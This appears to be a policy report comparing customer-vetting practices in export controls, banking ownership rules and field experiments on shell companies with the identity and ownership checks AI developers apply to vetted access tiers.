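Exporters face a similar problem. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, supplied a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. BIS said that this was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, and that Cadence had "reason to know" it. Cadence admitted 61 violations, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports and faced $140 million in combined penalties and forfeitures.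 A check of the customer's shareholders could have missed the problem, because the customer was the university itself under another name.

### Ownership thresholds

Most companies have more than one owner, so the rules set an ownership threshold. Under FinCEN's rule, a bank must identify every individual who owns at least 25 percent of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies. It must also identify one person with significant control, such as the chief executive. The FATF standard lets countries choose their own threshold, up to 25 percent. EU rules have generally counted holdings above 25 percent. The regulation that applies from July 2027 will also count holdings of exactly 25 percent and let the European Commission set a lower threshold for riskier kinds of company.

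The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned, even if its name is on no list, when one or more sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of it. BIS copied this approach in its affiliates rule of September 2025, which is now suspended. Both rules extend a restriction from an owner to a company, unlike the 25 percent tests, which determine whose name a bank must learn.

Suppose a businessman named Hale is both under sanctions and on the Entity List. He owns half of company A, which owns half of company B. The bank multiplies the shares along the chain:

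0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25

Hale therefore owns 25 percent of B, just enough that an American bank would have to identify him. If he sold a single share in A, he would fall below that threshold. The Treasury looks at each level of ownership separately instead of multiplying the percentages. It treats a company as sanctioned if a sanctioned party owns at least half of it, so Hale's half of A puts A under sanctions, and A's half of B puts B under sanctions too.

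Suppose five people each own 20 percent of company C. Each stake is below 25 percent, so the bank does not have to identify any of them as an owner and records only the person who controls the company. The Treasury's rule covers C if three of the five are under sanctions, because their shares total 60 percent, but not if only two are, because the total is then 40 percent.

| Rule | Company B (Hale owns half of A, which owns half of B) | Company C (five owners with 20 percent each, three of them listed) |
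|---|---|---|
| US bank rule, 25 percent or more | The bank must identify Hale | The bank need not identify any owner, only a person in control |
| EU rules before July 2027, generally more than 25 percent | Hale falls just short | No owner reaches the threshold; the bank looks for control by other means, then identifies senior managers |
| EU regulation from July 2027, 25 percent or more | The bank must identify Hale | The same, unless a lower threshold applies to that kind of company |
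| Treasury sanctions rule, 50 percent or more in total | Covers B | Covers C |
| BIS affiliates rule, 50 percent or more in total (suspended) | Would cover B | Would cover C |

Company C falls into a gap between the two American rules. A bank must not deal with C, but the ownership rule does not require the bank to collect the names that would show this. A careful bank asks about smaller shareholders anyway. The 50 percent test also has a gap. A sanctioned person who owns 49 percent of a company may effectively run it, yet the test leaves the company free to trade. The ownership rule does at least require the bank to identify that person.

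### The BIS affiliates rule

Until September 2025, BIS applied its end-user controls only to the parties and addresses on its lists. A subsidiary with a different name could therefore buy items that its listed parent could not, unless some other restriction applied. The affiliates rule, published on September 30, 2025, extended the controls to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed parties. It covered parties on the Entity List and the separate list of military end users, as well as certain parties under Treasury sanctions. According to Miller Chevalier, the rule was meant to reduce the risk of diversion.

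The rule moved much of the work to exporters. Screening a customer's name takes seconds, but tracing its owners through several countries can take days, and the records may be missing. If an exporter knew that a customer had a listed owner but not how much that owner held, it had to find out or apply for a license.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, during trade negotiations with China. In November 2026, shortly before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension with the trade truce between the two countries. As of December 2026, the rule is suspended but not repealed, and it will return in January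 unless BIS acts again. BIS extended the suspension without considering the public comments it had received on the rule, so the suspension is no evidence about whether the rule worked.

BIS used a different ownership test in November 2026, when it restricted the use of advanced chips in data centers that rent out computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license requirement now applies if a data center provides "significant" computing to a company that has its headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The data center has to know who the customer's ultimate parent is, but it doesn't have to add up ownership percentages or find the parent on a list. A chain of shell companies can hide an ultimate parent just as effectively as it hides a shareholder.

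### What happened when researchers posed as customers

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman asked firms for service to test whether they follow the ownership rules. They began with corporate service providers, which set up and sell companies. International rules require that such a company be traceable to its real owner, so a provider should ask for identification before selling one.

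*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two rounds of the experiment. In the first round, during 2010 and 2011, the researchers sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 providers in more than 170 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. The consultants asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and parts of the wording, so that some customers looked harmless and others like corrupt officials or financiers of terrorism.

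The providers sent 2,781 replies. They refused the business in about 27 percent of them and asked for photo identification in another 51 percent, though only about half of those requests were for an authenticated copy. They asked for no identification in the remaining 22 percent, which means they would have given a company to an anonymous buyer in three in ten of the replies that offered one.

Untraceable companies were harder to get in tax havens than in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 providers in offshore centers, on average, to get one offer, compared with about 10 in the countries of the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy states. American providers usually ignored the emails. But of the 336 American replies that offered a company, 274 included no request for identification, even though the United States had done a great deal to spread the rule requiring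 it.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) reported in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* that a hint of terrorism reduced both the number of offers of anonymous companies and the number of providers who asked for proper identification, evidently because some providers avoided the customer altogether. Signs of corruption also lowered compliance, as did an offer to pay extra. Mentioning international law made no significant difference.

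The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of tougher laws. Offers that required no identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of approaches, while demands for authenticated identification fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Findley and colleagues put little weight on these changes because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but they concluded that it was hard to argue the rules had become more effective.

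Many of these providers were small and unregulated, so one might expect banks to be stricter. For the later experiment, the researchers legally formed a dozen companies and emailed banks to ask for corporate accounts. They used their own names and gave no false information, but did not mention that the inquiries were part of a study. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), companies from Australia and New Zealand represented low risk, those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles represented a risk of tax evasion, and those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented a risk of corruption. A trust and an unfinished company in Pakistan represented a risk of terrorist financing. The emails also mentioned a turnover of $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

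Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent over 15,000 emails to about 5,000 banks, covering every country with banks on the international wire network. Roughly 23 percent of the emails received a reply. Banks' responses differed only slightly with risk, although 116 scholars of international political economy had predicted a strong reaction before the results came in. In the abstract published with their replication data, the researchers call banks "moderately responsive to risk" and unresponsive to reward. In an earlier draft, the clearest effects were for customers from Pakistan and customers who insisted on secrecy. Banks ignored or refused these customers more often, but did not demand better documents from the rest of them.

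About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not specify that the documents had to belong to the real owner, so a passport from the researcher who wrote the email would have been enough. The nominee problem arose here too, before anybody had tried to deceive the bank.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) suggest in *Banking bad?* that banks follow fixed routines rather than weighing each customer. This fits the finding that banks treated the $30 million company much like the others, since a greedy bank would have courted it and a cautious one would have asked it more questions. The experiment is limited because email replies come early in the process, and a bank that starts with a standard list of documents may ask harder questions before it opens the account. A bank can also screen out a customer by not answering, but that probably explains little of the silence here,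 because about three-quarters of the banks had also ignored a harmless test message.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, acquired a branch in Estonia in 2007 that served thousands of customers from outside the country. Many were shell companies connected to Russia and other former Soviet states. By 2015, around €200 billion had flowed through the non-resident accounts. When lawyers hired by the bank examined about 6,200 of these customers, starting with those that showed the most warning signs, they considered the vast majority suspicious.

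These companies did not usually need forged papers. A British partnership, for example, was a genuine legal entity with a registration number and an address, but its registered partners might be two more companies in an offshore center. The branch could fill its files without learning whose money it was handling. In 2013 Howard Wilkinson, a manager at the branch, warned head office about one such partnership, which had told the British register that it was dormant while moving large sums through Danske.

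According to the US Justice Department, employees at the branch helped customers hide the true nature of their transactions, including by using shell companies to obscure who owned the funds. Danske pleaded guilty in the United States in December 2022 to defrauding American banks, which had processed its customers' dollar payments because of its false assurances, and agreed to forfeit $2 billion. Those banks relied on Danske's checks, as a cloud company may rely on a reseller's. Because employees helped with the concealment, the case is weak evidence about how well honest staff can see through a shell company, but much better evidence that a complete customer file is of little use when the people who compile it don't want to know who the owner is.

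### Registers of owners

A government register of company owners would let banks and exporters check what a customer says about its ownership. Congress required such a register in a law that took effect in January 2021, and *Demystifying beneficial ownership* (Balani, 2022) describes the final reporting rule that FinCEN issued in September 2022. Reporting began in January 2024. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to have to file, mostly small ones, because large and heavily regulated companies were exempt.

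Several companies and business groups challenged the law in court, and judges repeatedly halted and revived the deadlines. In March 2025 the Treasury gave up most of the scheme with an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States and removed the duty to report American owners. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report. A Delaware shell company no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it, even though Findley and colleagues had found providers in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada especially careless. American banks must still ask corporate customers about their owners, but for domestic companies they have no national register to check the answers against.

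The European Union went further. In 2015 it required member states to create ownership registers, and in 2018 it required them to open the registers to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and civil society groups that work on financial crime. Member states had until July 2026 to put these access rules into law. Banks and authorities keep their access. The directive also requires the bodies that run the registers to verify the information, which many had accepted without checking.

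Britain's public register of company owners had a serious weakness. Findley and colleagues found that it once included an owner named Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven", and another called Mr XXXXXX. In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors and owners to verify their identities. This should remove obviously fake names, but it will be less effective against a real person who verifies his own identity and falsely claims to own a company that belongs to someone else.

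### What AI developers ask about identity and ownership

To identify individuals, AI developers now use much the same methods as an online bank. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers outside its security program may also face ID and selfie checks, for example when they want certain capabilities. Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the images. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said a change to the company's privacy policy concerned a small group of users with flagged accounts, who could verify themselves as part of an appeal.

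Since April 2025, OpenAI has required businesses to verify themselves before using some of its advanced models. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reported in *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* that one person's ID could at first verify only one organization every 90 days. A limit like this makes it harder to open many accounts, because each one needs another person's ID, but it does little to stop a customer who needs only one.

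The checks on companies are less thorough, since Anthropic's checklist for organizations leaves out their owners. The researchers would have counted that list as a failure if a bank had sent it in reply to their emails, because it covers verifying the representative but not the owner. Anthropic is breaking no rule, since the bank regulations do not apply to it, but the task it has set itself requires knowing who the owners are.

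In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled from places where it does not offer its products, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The bar includes any company "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies with headquarters in those places. Anthropic explained in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that customers had been getting around its regional limits through subsidiaries in other countries. It feared that governments could compel such customers to share data or help intelligence services, and that the customers could train rival models on Claude's answers. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the firms that might lose access, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

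Anthropic's ownership threshold is slightly looser than the Treasury's. If a Chinese company took Hale's place in the earlier example, it would own exactly half of company A, which is not "more than 50%". Anthropic could still refuse A under its broader ban on companies subject to control from China. As a private supplier, it can turn a customer away on suspicion, without proving exactly who owns it. It can also keep its rule during trade talks, while BIS has suspended its own. The drawback is that people such as the engineers at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore lose access, however harmless their work is.

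The bar is likely to work best against large, well-known companies and worst against shell companies created to get around it. Anybody can discover that a subsidiary belongs to ByteDance, but Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how it would find the owners of a small, obscure private company. American companies need not report their owners to FinCEN, and an offshore company's register may be closed to outsiders, so Anthropic may have to take the customer's word, as banks often do. The failure that Findley, Nielson and Sharman found among banks would very probably recur here.

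An AI developer often cannot tell who is using a business customer's software, and ordinary bank checks do not address this problem. A bank usually knows which people may use a company's account because it gives them permission to make payments. After the June 2026 order on foreign nationals, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that the restriction could reach foreign employees who used the models indirectly, as well as automated systems that sent requests on those employees' behalf.

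Even a perfect check of the right person would reveal little about what that person intends. The men who carried out the attacks of September 11, 2001, opened American bank accounts in their own names and showed their passports. Someone who plans to misuse a model for the first time may likewise have a clean record and a valid driver's license. Identity checks are more useful against people who already have a record. A developer that has banned a customer can recognize the same face or document if that customer returns. Checks also give investigators a name to follow if something goes wrong, which may deter people who fear being caught but will not deter someone who expects to be dead or out of reach by then.

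## Screening names and judging the stated purpose before approval

Once a supplier knows who a customer is, it has to decide whether to serve them. It can check the name against a list of people and companies that somebody already distrusts, but this cannot catch a bad actor who isn't listed yet. It can also ask what the customer wants the product for and judge whether the answer is believable. That might catch someone the list misses, though most of the evidence comes from the customer.

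### A license application at BIS

Suppose the manufacturer of the weather radar applies to BIS for its export license. It files online, names the parties to the sale, describes the radar, and gives its classification, quantity and value. It states the specific end use, such as tracking storms near the runways. BIS has nine days to refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which then have 30 days to make recommendations. Some delays, such as the time the applicant takes to answer questions, do not count toward these limits.

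For some exports, the buyer must also sign an *end-use statement*. On the standard American form, the purchaser and the ultimate consignee describe their business and what they will do with the goods. They promise not to resell or re-export the goods except as US rules allow, and to tell the exporter if the facts or their intentions change. Many exports to China worth more than $50,000 need a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce instead. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) revised this requirement. A buyer can invent a company more easily than a ministry, but the ministry's signature is a weak safeguard if the Chinese government itself wants the goods for its armed forces.

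A dishonest buyer can also sign such a statement, and Miller Chevalier lists falsified end-user statements among the features of recent enforcement cases. The statement is still useful after a violation, because a buyer who has broken a written promise cannot easily claim to have misunderstood the rules. Before approval, it mainly helps by giving reviewers specific claims to check. They can find out whether the airport exists, is large enough to need this radar and has bought similar equipment before. They can also compare the statement with intelligence reports that the exporter never sees.

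The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seldom visits buyers before deciding on a license. It completed 54 pre-license checks in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025) and processed roughly 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025. The periods overlap by only nine months, but the figures work out to roughly one visit for every 565 applications. Reviewers therefore judge nearly all applications on paper. Visiting every buyer would be wasteful, since many are established companies that have bought the same goods for years, but at this rate even an unfamiliar buyer will probably not be visited before the goods leave.

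Reviewers who are unsure can approve a sale with conditions, such as limits on where the buyer may use the goods or a requirement that the exporter keep certain records, but these help only if the buyer and exporter follow them. *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (Edwards, 2026) describes a license that let a company related to the camera maker Teledyne FLIR demonstrate products in China. The company had to record the date, the customer's identity and general location, and the model or serial number of each item it showed. BIS alleged that it had not kept these records, which would have made it hard to check whether the demonstrations stayed within the license.

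Conditions for AI chips are much more elaborate. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips, which BIS had previously presumed it would refuse. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- its shipments of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to customers in the United States;
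- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment;
- the recipient will run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of these certifications. Although the laboratory can measure a chip's speed, nobody can measure in advance how carefully a Chinese data center will check its customers, so the exporter has to vouch for another company's future conduct.

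### Screening names against lists

Exporters check the parties to a sale against several government lists before shipping. Officials do the same with license applications, using internal lists as well as public ones.

| List | Who is on it | What happens after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Foreign parties that US agencies consider a risk to national security or foreign policy | The exporter needs a license, which BIS usually refuses |
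| Address-only entries on the Entity List | Addresses that BIS associates with diversion, whatever the names of the companies there | The exporter needs a license to ship there |
| Unverified List | Foreign parties that BIS could not confirm were genuine, usually because it could not complete an end-use check | The exporter cannot use license exceptions, and needs a signed statement from the party before shipping goods that require no license |
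| State Department watch list | About 295,000 parties of interest to the officials who license arms exports | Officials look more closely at the application and may order a check |

The Unverified List is for doubtful cases. BIS can list a company without showing that it did anything wrong, and the company can come off the list if BIS later confirms that it is genuine. The consequences are therefore milder than those of the Entity List, although many exporters would rather find another customer than deal with the extra paperwork.

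A list of names cannot include a company that did not exist when officials wrote the list. BIS added about 140 parties to the Entity List in 2025 but, according to Miller Chevalier, made no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. A trader who registered a new company in January 2026 could have used it through at least the end of June without its name being added. Unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies are another gap while BIS's affiliates rule remains suspended.

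BIS introduced address-only entries in June 2024 because registering a new company is easier than moving to a new building. The first ones covered addresses in Hong Kong that many shell companies had shared. Screening software that compares only names will miss these entries. According to Edwards, BIS alleged that another Teledyne affiliate shipped thermal cameras to a listed address eight times in 2024 without a license. Address entries can also cast suspicion on honest companies that rent offices in the same building.

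Screening by name causes many false alarms. People can spell the same Arabic, Russian or Chinese name several ways in the Latin alphabet, and thousands of people may share it. If screening software requires an exact match, it will miss someone listed as Mohammed who writes his name Muhammad. If it accepts similar spellings, it will flag many unrelated people. Somebody then has to compare birth dates, addresses or registration numbers, if the list includes them.

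Name screening can create a lot of work. In fiscal year 2025, the State Department's arms licensing office reviewed 173,514 name matches, up from 102,907 the year before, according to a summary of the department's report by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The office started end-use checks on just over 390 export authorizations or requests, or about one for every 440 matches. Officials can also order checks for other reasons, so they must have resolved almost all the matches without one. The figures don't show how many matches were mistakes, since a correct match may also need no visit. But a reviewer who has cleared hundreds of harmless matches in a row may be less alert to one that is a real concern.

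Mistakes on the Entity List are hard to correct. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and sometimes other agencies, can add a party by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. The committee reviews the list regularly. A listed company can ask for removal, but it cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals process if the request is denied, according to the regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile. These rules lead to fewer false acceptances but more false refusals.

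### Red flags

Because lists miss newcomers, BIS also publishes *red flags*, or signs that a sale may not be what it seems. In one example, a small bakery orders sophisticated computers. Other signs include a buyer who is vague about the end use, pays cash for something most companies would finance, turns down the installation and training that normally come with the product, or gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination.

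An exporter can generally take the customer's word about the end use unless there is a red flag. It then has to ask questions until it has a satisfactory explanation, and if it can't get one, it should abandon the sale or take the matter to BIS. Telling sales staff not to ask doesn't protect the exporter, because "knowledge" under the export rules includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the government can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out.

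Noticing the signs may not be enough if a company applies what it learns to only one name, as Cadence, the chip-design software company, did. Its legal team found red flags connecting its customer to the Chinese military university and worked to end the relationship. According to Miller Chevalier, BIS said that Cadence still went on to export to another organization associated with the same customer.

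BIS has added red flags as evasion has changed. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that BIS published eight more in December 2024, along with new chip controls. In May 2025, BIS issued further guidance on the diversion of AI chips. It told sellers to look harder at customers with no record of buying such chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted them broadly. It also told them to ask whether a data center had the infrastructure to run the chips it was ordering. This is a good test of a stated purpose because large numbers of AI chips need a great deal of electricity and cooling, which are harder to fake than a statement on a form.

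Red-flag checks depend on exporters noticing something odd, but BIS has recently moved toward requiring them to investigate. The suspended affiliates rule would give exporters an "affirmative responsibility" to find out about listed owners, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Even without the rule, BIS has cautioned exporters to assess red flags when dealing with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company, as Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* notes. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers.

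That rule also covers purposes that change. Its license requirement for data centers that serve companies based in China and certain other places applies when an exporter knows that the computing power will exceed the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H200 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that a data center that starts with other customers and later passes this limit needs a license at that point, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The original statement of purpose may have been true when the buyer signed it.

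### How banks rate customers and record a purpose

A bank has too many customers to investigate each one as closely as BIS can investigate a license application, so it sorts them by risk. When a customer opens an account, staff or software consider what kind of customer it is, where it operates, which services it wants and how much money it expects to move. A bakery with one shop and a local checking account would normally rate as low risk. A company that sends money abroad for strangers would rate much higher, even if it is honest, because criminals could use it to hide the source of their funds.

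American rules do not prescribe a formula or a number of risk categories. They also let a bank infer the purpose of many accounts from the product. A bank can presume that someone opening an ordinary savings account wants to save, without asking. For a business account, the bank usually records the line of business, the expected payments and the countries involved. This is much less specific than an export license application, which concerns a particular item and its use. For example, a company that describes its business as "consulting" could receive almost any payment from almost anyone and still fit that description.

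*Enhanced due diligence* is the closer examination banks must give certain higher-risk customers. Under the international standard, these customers include senior foreign politicians, their families and close associates, because they may be handling bribes or stolen public money. The bank must get senior management's approval, establish where the customer's wealth came from and watch the account more closely. Banks must also look harder at accounts they hold for foreign banks, whose own customers they cannot see, and at business connected with countries that the Financial Action Task Force singles out. US law requires special care with foreign customers' private banking accounts of at least $1 million.

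Asking about the source of wealth is more demanding than asking about purpose, because other people and institutions should have records of how a customer got the money, and there are no such records of the customer's plans for the account. A minister who earns $60,000 a year and deposits $5 million has to explain the difference, and the bank can ask for a sale contract, a tax return or a will.

The value of a risk rating depends on what the bank does with it. The banks that Findley, Nielson and Sharman emailed turned away some risky-looking customers but did not ask the rest for better documents. A bank that simply avoids customers with high risk scores saves the work of investigating them, but leaves the honest ones without an account.

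AI developers also have tiers, but Anthropic's are based mainly on what the customer will receive. A penetration-testing firm must provide more evidence for Red Team Access than for Defense Access because the model will help it do more, even though the firm is equally trustworthy in both cases. This makes sense because the harm a model could do depends heavily on its capabilities. OpenAI's public criteria explicitly combine the customer's risk and intended use, which is closer to a bank's approach.

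### The Validated End-User program

BIS created the *Validated End-User program* in 2007 because reviewing every shipment separately makes little sense when a factory needs hundreds of similar deliveries a year. Once BIS approves a trusted recipient, suppliers can send approved items to that recipient's approved sites without individual licenses. This is the closest export precedent for a vetted AI tier, where a developer approves a customer once and does not review the purpose of each request beforehand.

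The program covers recipients in China and India. Candidates must describe the items they want and agree to let US officials visit. The committee that manages the Entity List considers their record of using goods only for appropriate purposes, their compliance with US controls and their relationships with other companies. It also considers whether a visit is necessary before approval. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, every agency on the committee must agree to grant the status, but a majority can revoke it.

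BIS sets conditions on approval in the program's main rule. Recipients in China may use the items only for civil purposes, while those in India may also use them for military ones. All recipients must keep the items at sites they control unless BIS lets them pass the items on, and must promptly report any important change in what they told the government. Before the first shipment, the supplier needs the recipient's written certification about the end use. The supplier must also tell the recipient in writing what it is shipping under the program. Officials periodically review suppliers' and recipients' records. The program excludes missile technology, even for reliable recipients.

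The best-known holders of the status were foreign chipmakers with factories in China. They included Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan, which held it for its Nanjing site. A plant in Dalian that Intel had sold to SK Hynix also had the status. In 2023 the Biden administration expanded the program so that some of these companies could receive most American equipment and technology for their Chinese factories without a license.

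The Trump administration ended this arrangement in 2025. On September 2, BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) revoked the Samsung, SK Hynix and Dalian authorizations, effective December 31. Fortune's *US pulls TSMC waiver China shipments chip supplies* (2025) reported that TSMC also lost its authorization for Nanjing. BIS did not accuse the companies of misuse. In *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), it called the program a loophole and said no American-owned chip factory in China had the same privilege. It intended to grant licenses for what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not for expansion or better technology.

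The companies' record of compliance did not protect them when the government changed its mind about what Chinese factories should be able to make. BIS expected that removing the three authorizations would add 1,000 license applications a year, about 3 percent of its 2025 total. Its published burden estimate of 495 hours covers filling in the forms, at about half an hour each, but not the time officials would spend reviewing them. By the end of December the government had compromised by giving Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses for 2026, according to two people cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. An annual license still avoids a separate decision on each shipment, but the government can reconsider the terms every year without revoking anything.

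An AI developer could copy several features of the program. It could limit approval to particular capabilities, require customers to report important changes, and set an expiry date instead of relying on revocation. Site visits are harder to copy. A chip factory costs billions of dollars and stays in one place, and only a handful of companies had the status. A security firm may consist of five people working from home, and a developer may have thousands of such firms to assess. A visit would confirm that a firm exists but show little about what it intends to ask the model.

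### Confirming what a security researcher does

A security researcher applying for vetted access might write that she tests hospital networks with the owners' permission and needs help confirming which flaws an intruder could exploit. That purpose is sensible, but an intruder would claim it too. Checking the applicant's name against government lists will not help much, because few people who break into networks are listed under their real names.

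The statement is in one respect harder to test than an export end-use statement. A weather radar suits only some purposes, so a reviewer can ask whether the airport needs one of that size. A model that finds software flaws is as useful to a thief as to a security tester, and the reviewer has nothing like the data center's power supply to check. Some red flags still apply, such as a firm with no trace of earlier work, or one that asks for attack tools when it says it only sorts security alerts. But many honest researchers work alone, prefer privacy or have just started out, so a developer that refused everyone who showed such a sign would lose many of the people it wanted to help.

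The most useful evidence would come from the owner of the systems under test, who has a reason to care whether the tester's account is true. A developer could call the hospital, using a number it found itself, and ask whether it hired this tester for these dates. For a website, the developer could ask the owner to publish a code on the site, as companies already do to prove they control an internet domain. The code would show that someone in control of the site had consented. This method would not cover research on software that millions of people use, because no single owner can give permission for every copy.

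For that kind of work, a developer could ask a software maker or a bug bounty platform to confirm that the applicant had reported real flaws responsibly. A public credit also helps if the developer confirms that it belongs to the applicant and not to someone with the same name. Anthropic already accepts some such evidence, including CVE credits and client references, and it could ask small firms for a way to contact the clients behind their redacted contracts. A developer could also ask biologists for approval from their institution's biosafety committee, if it confirms that approval with the institution.

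These checks take time, and clients may not want an AI company to know that somebody is testing their defenses. They are easiest to justify for the highest tiers, where there are fewer applicants and a false acceptance could do more harm. Evidence about one engagement also needs an end date. A tester whose contract with the hospital ends in March can't use it to justify testing in April, even though her identity and qualifications haven't changed.

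Even well-confirmed experience does not guarantee good intentions. In 2025, US prosecutors charged an incident-response manager and a ransomware negotiator, both from genuine cybersecurity companies, with carrying out ransomware attacks. Both pleaded guilty. Their employers could have truthfully confirmed their jobs and skills.

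## Inspecting use after approval

An end-use check lets the government see whether a buyer has kept the promises recorded in its license and signed end-use statement. For the weather radar, an American official might visit the airport, ask to see the radar, compare its serial number with the shipping papers and ask the staff what they use it for. BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications, in which officials visit after the goods have arrived.

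### The five steps of an end-use check

Commerce OIG, the Commerce Department's internal auditor, divides the process into five steps:

1. Targeting: a BIS specialist searches shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes a check to a supervisor.
2. Scheduling: the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The officer who will make the visit arranges it with the American embassy and the host government.
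3. Inspection: the officer visits the company, looks for the goods, asks how it uses them and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.
4. Documentation: the specialist has five days to enter the results and a recommended rating in BIS's case system. The supervisor decides the final rating and closes the check.
5. Reporting: if the result is bad, the specialist passes it on to the people who investigate companies and review license applications.

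A check receives one of three ratings. It is *favorable* if the company is using the item as the license and the regulations allow. It is *unfavorable* if the officer finds signs of a violation, such as diversion to another user. It is *unverified* if the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or could not account for the goods. An unverified rating is hard to interpret because a company that nobody can find at its address may be a shell company that has already sent the goods elsewhere, or an honest firm that has moved.

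After an unfavorable rating, the specialist must open an investigative lead, which may become a criminal or administrative case. After an unfavorable or unverified rating, the specialist must put the company on an internal watch list so that officials examine its future license applications more closely. BIS may also add a company with an unverified rating to the public Unverified List.

### Advance notice and the host government

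An American export officer has no power to enter a building in another country, so the company being inspected normally knows about the visit beforehand. How much this matters depends on the goods. A factory can't easily move a machine the size of a bus, and the officer can check the serial number to confirm it is the right one. Small electronic parts are easier to move, and many have no individual number. The company may also really have used the parts in its own products, which leaves the officer with little to examine except paperwork.

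The host government can delay or refuse a visit. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would add a company to the Unverified List if its government prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60. The policy gives governments a reason to cooperate, but it can also punish an honest company for its government's decision.

BIS has few people to make the visits. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst posted abroad, who carried out most of its checks. Each officer covers a region, but some countries are not in any of these regions. BIS sends pairs of agents from the United States to those countries, where they typically make 25 to 30 checks in a week. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), BIS can check companies in such a country only once every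 two or three years.

The subcommittee's staff found that BIS had made only five Russia-related checks in Armenia in those two years and none in Georgia. Yet four large American chipmakers nearly doubled their exports to the two countries between 2021 and 2022, and their exports to Armenia in 2023 were almost 12 times the 2021 level. BIS officials told the staff that they would make many more checks if they could hire more officers, and Congress has since provided money for this.

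In a 2025 report on firearms exports, GAO found a conflict of interest among some of the other officials who make checks. Commerce staff who promote American exports to a foreign firearms distributor may later have to inspect that distributor, and a bad report could end the sales they helped arrange.

### The audit of checks on Russia and Belarus

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States imposed strict export controls on Russia and Belarus. BIS refuses licenses for the controlled goods as a matter of policy, so its specialists focus on checking shipments that might reach Russia through other countries. In May 2026 Commerce OIG published an audit of these checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

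| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 | 38 | 94 | 676 |

The Senate subcommittee's staff counted 1,304 checks for the same period, apparently because they included any check related to diversion to Russia. The auditors counted only those that BIS had recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus.

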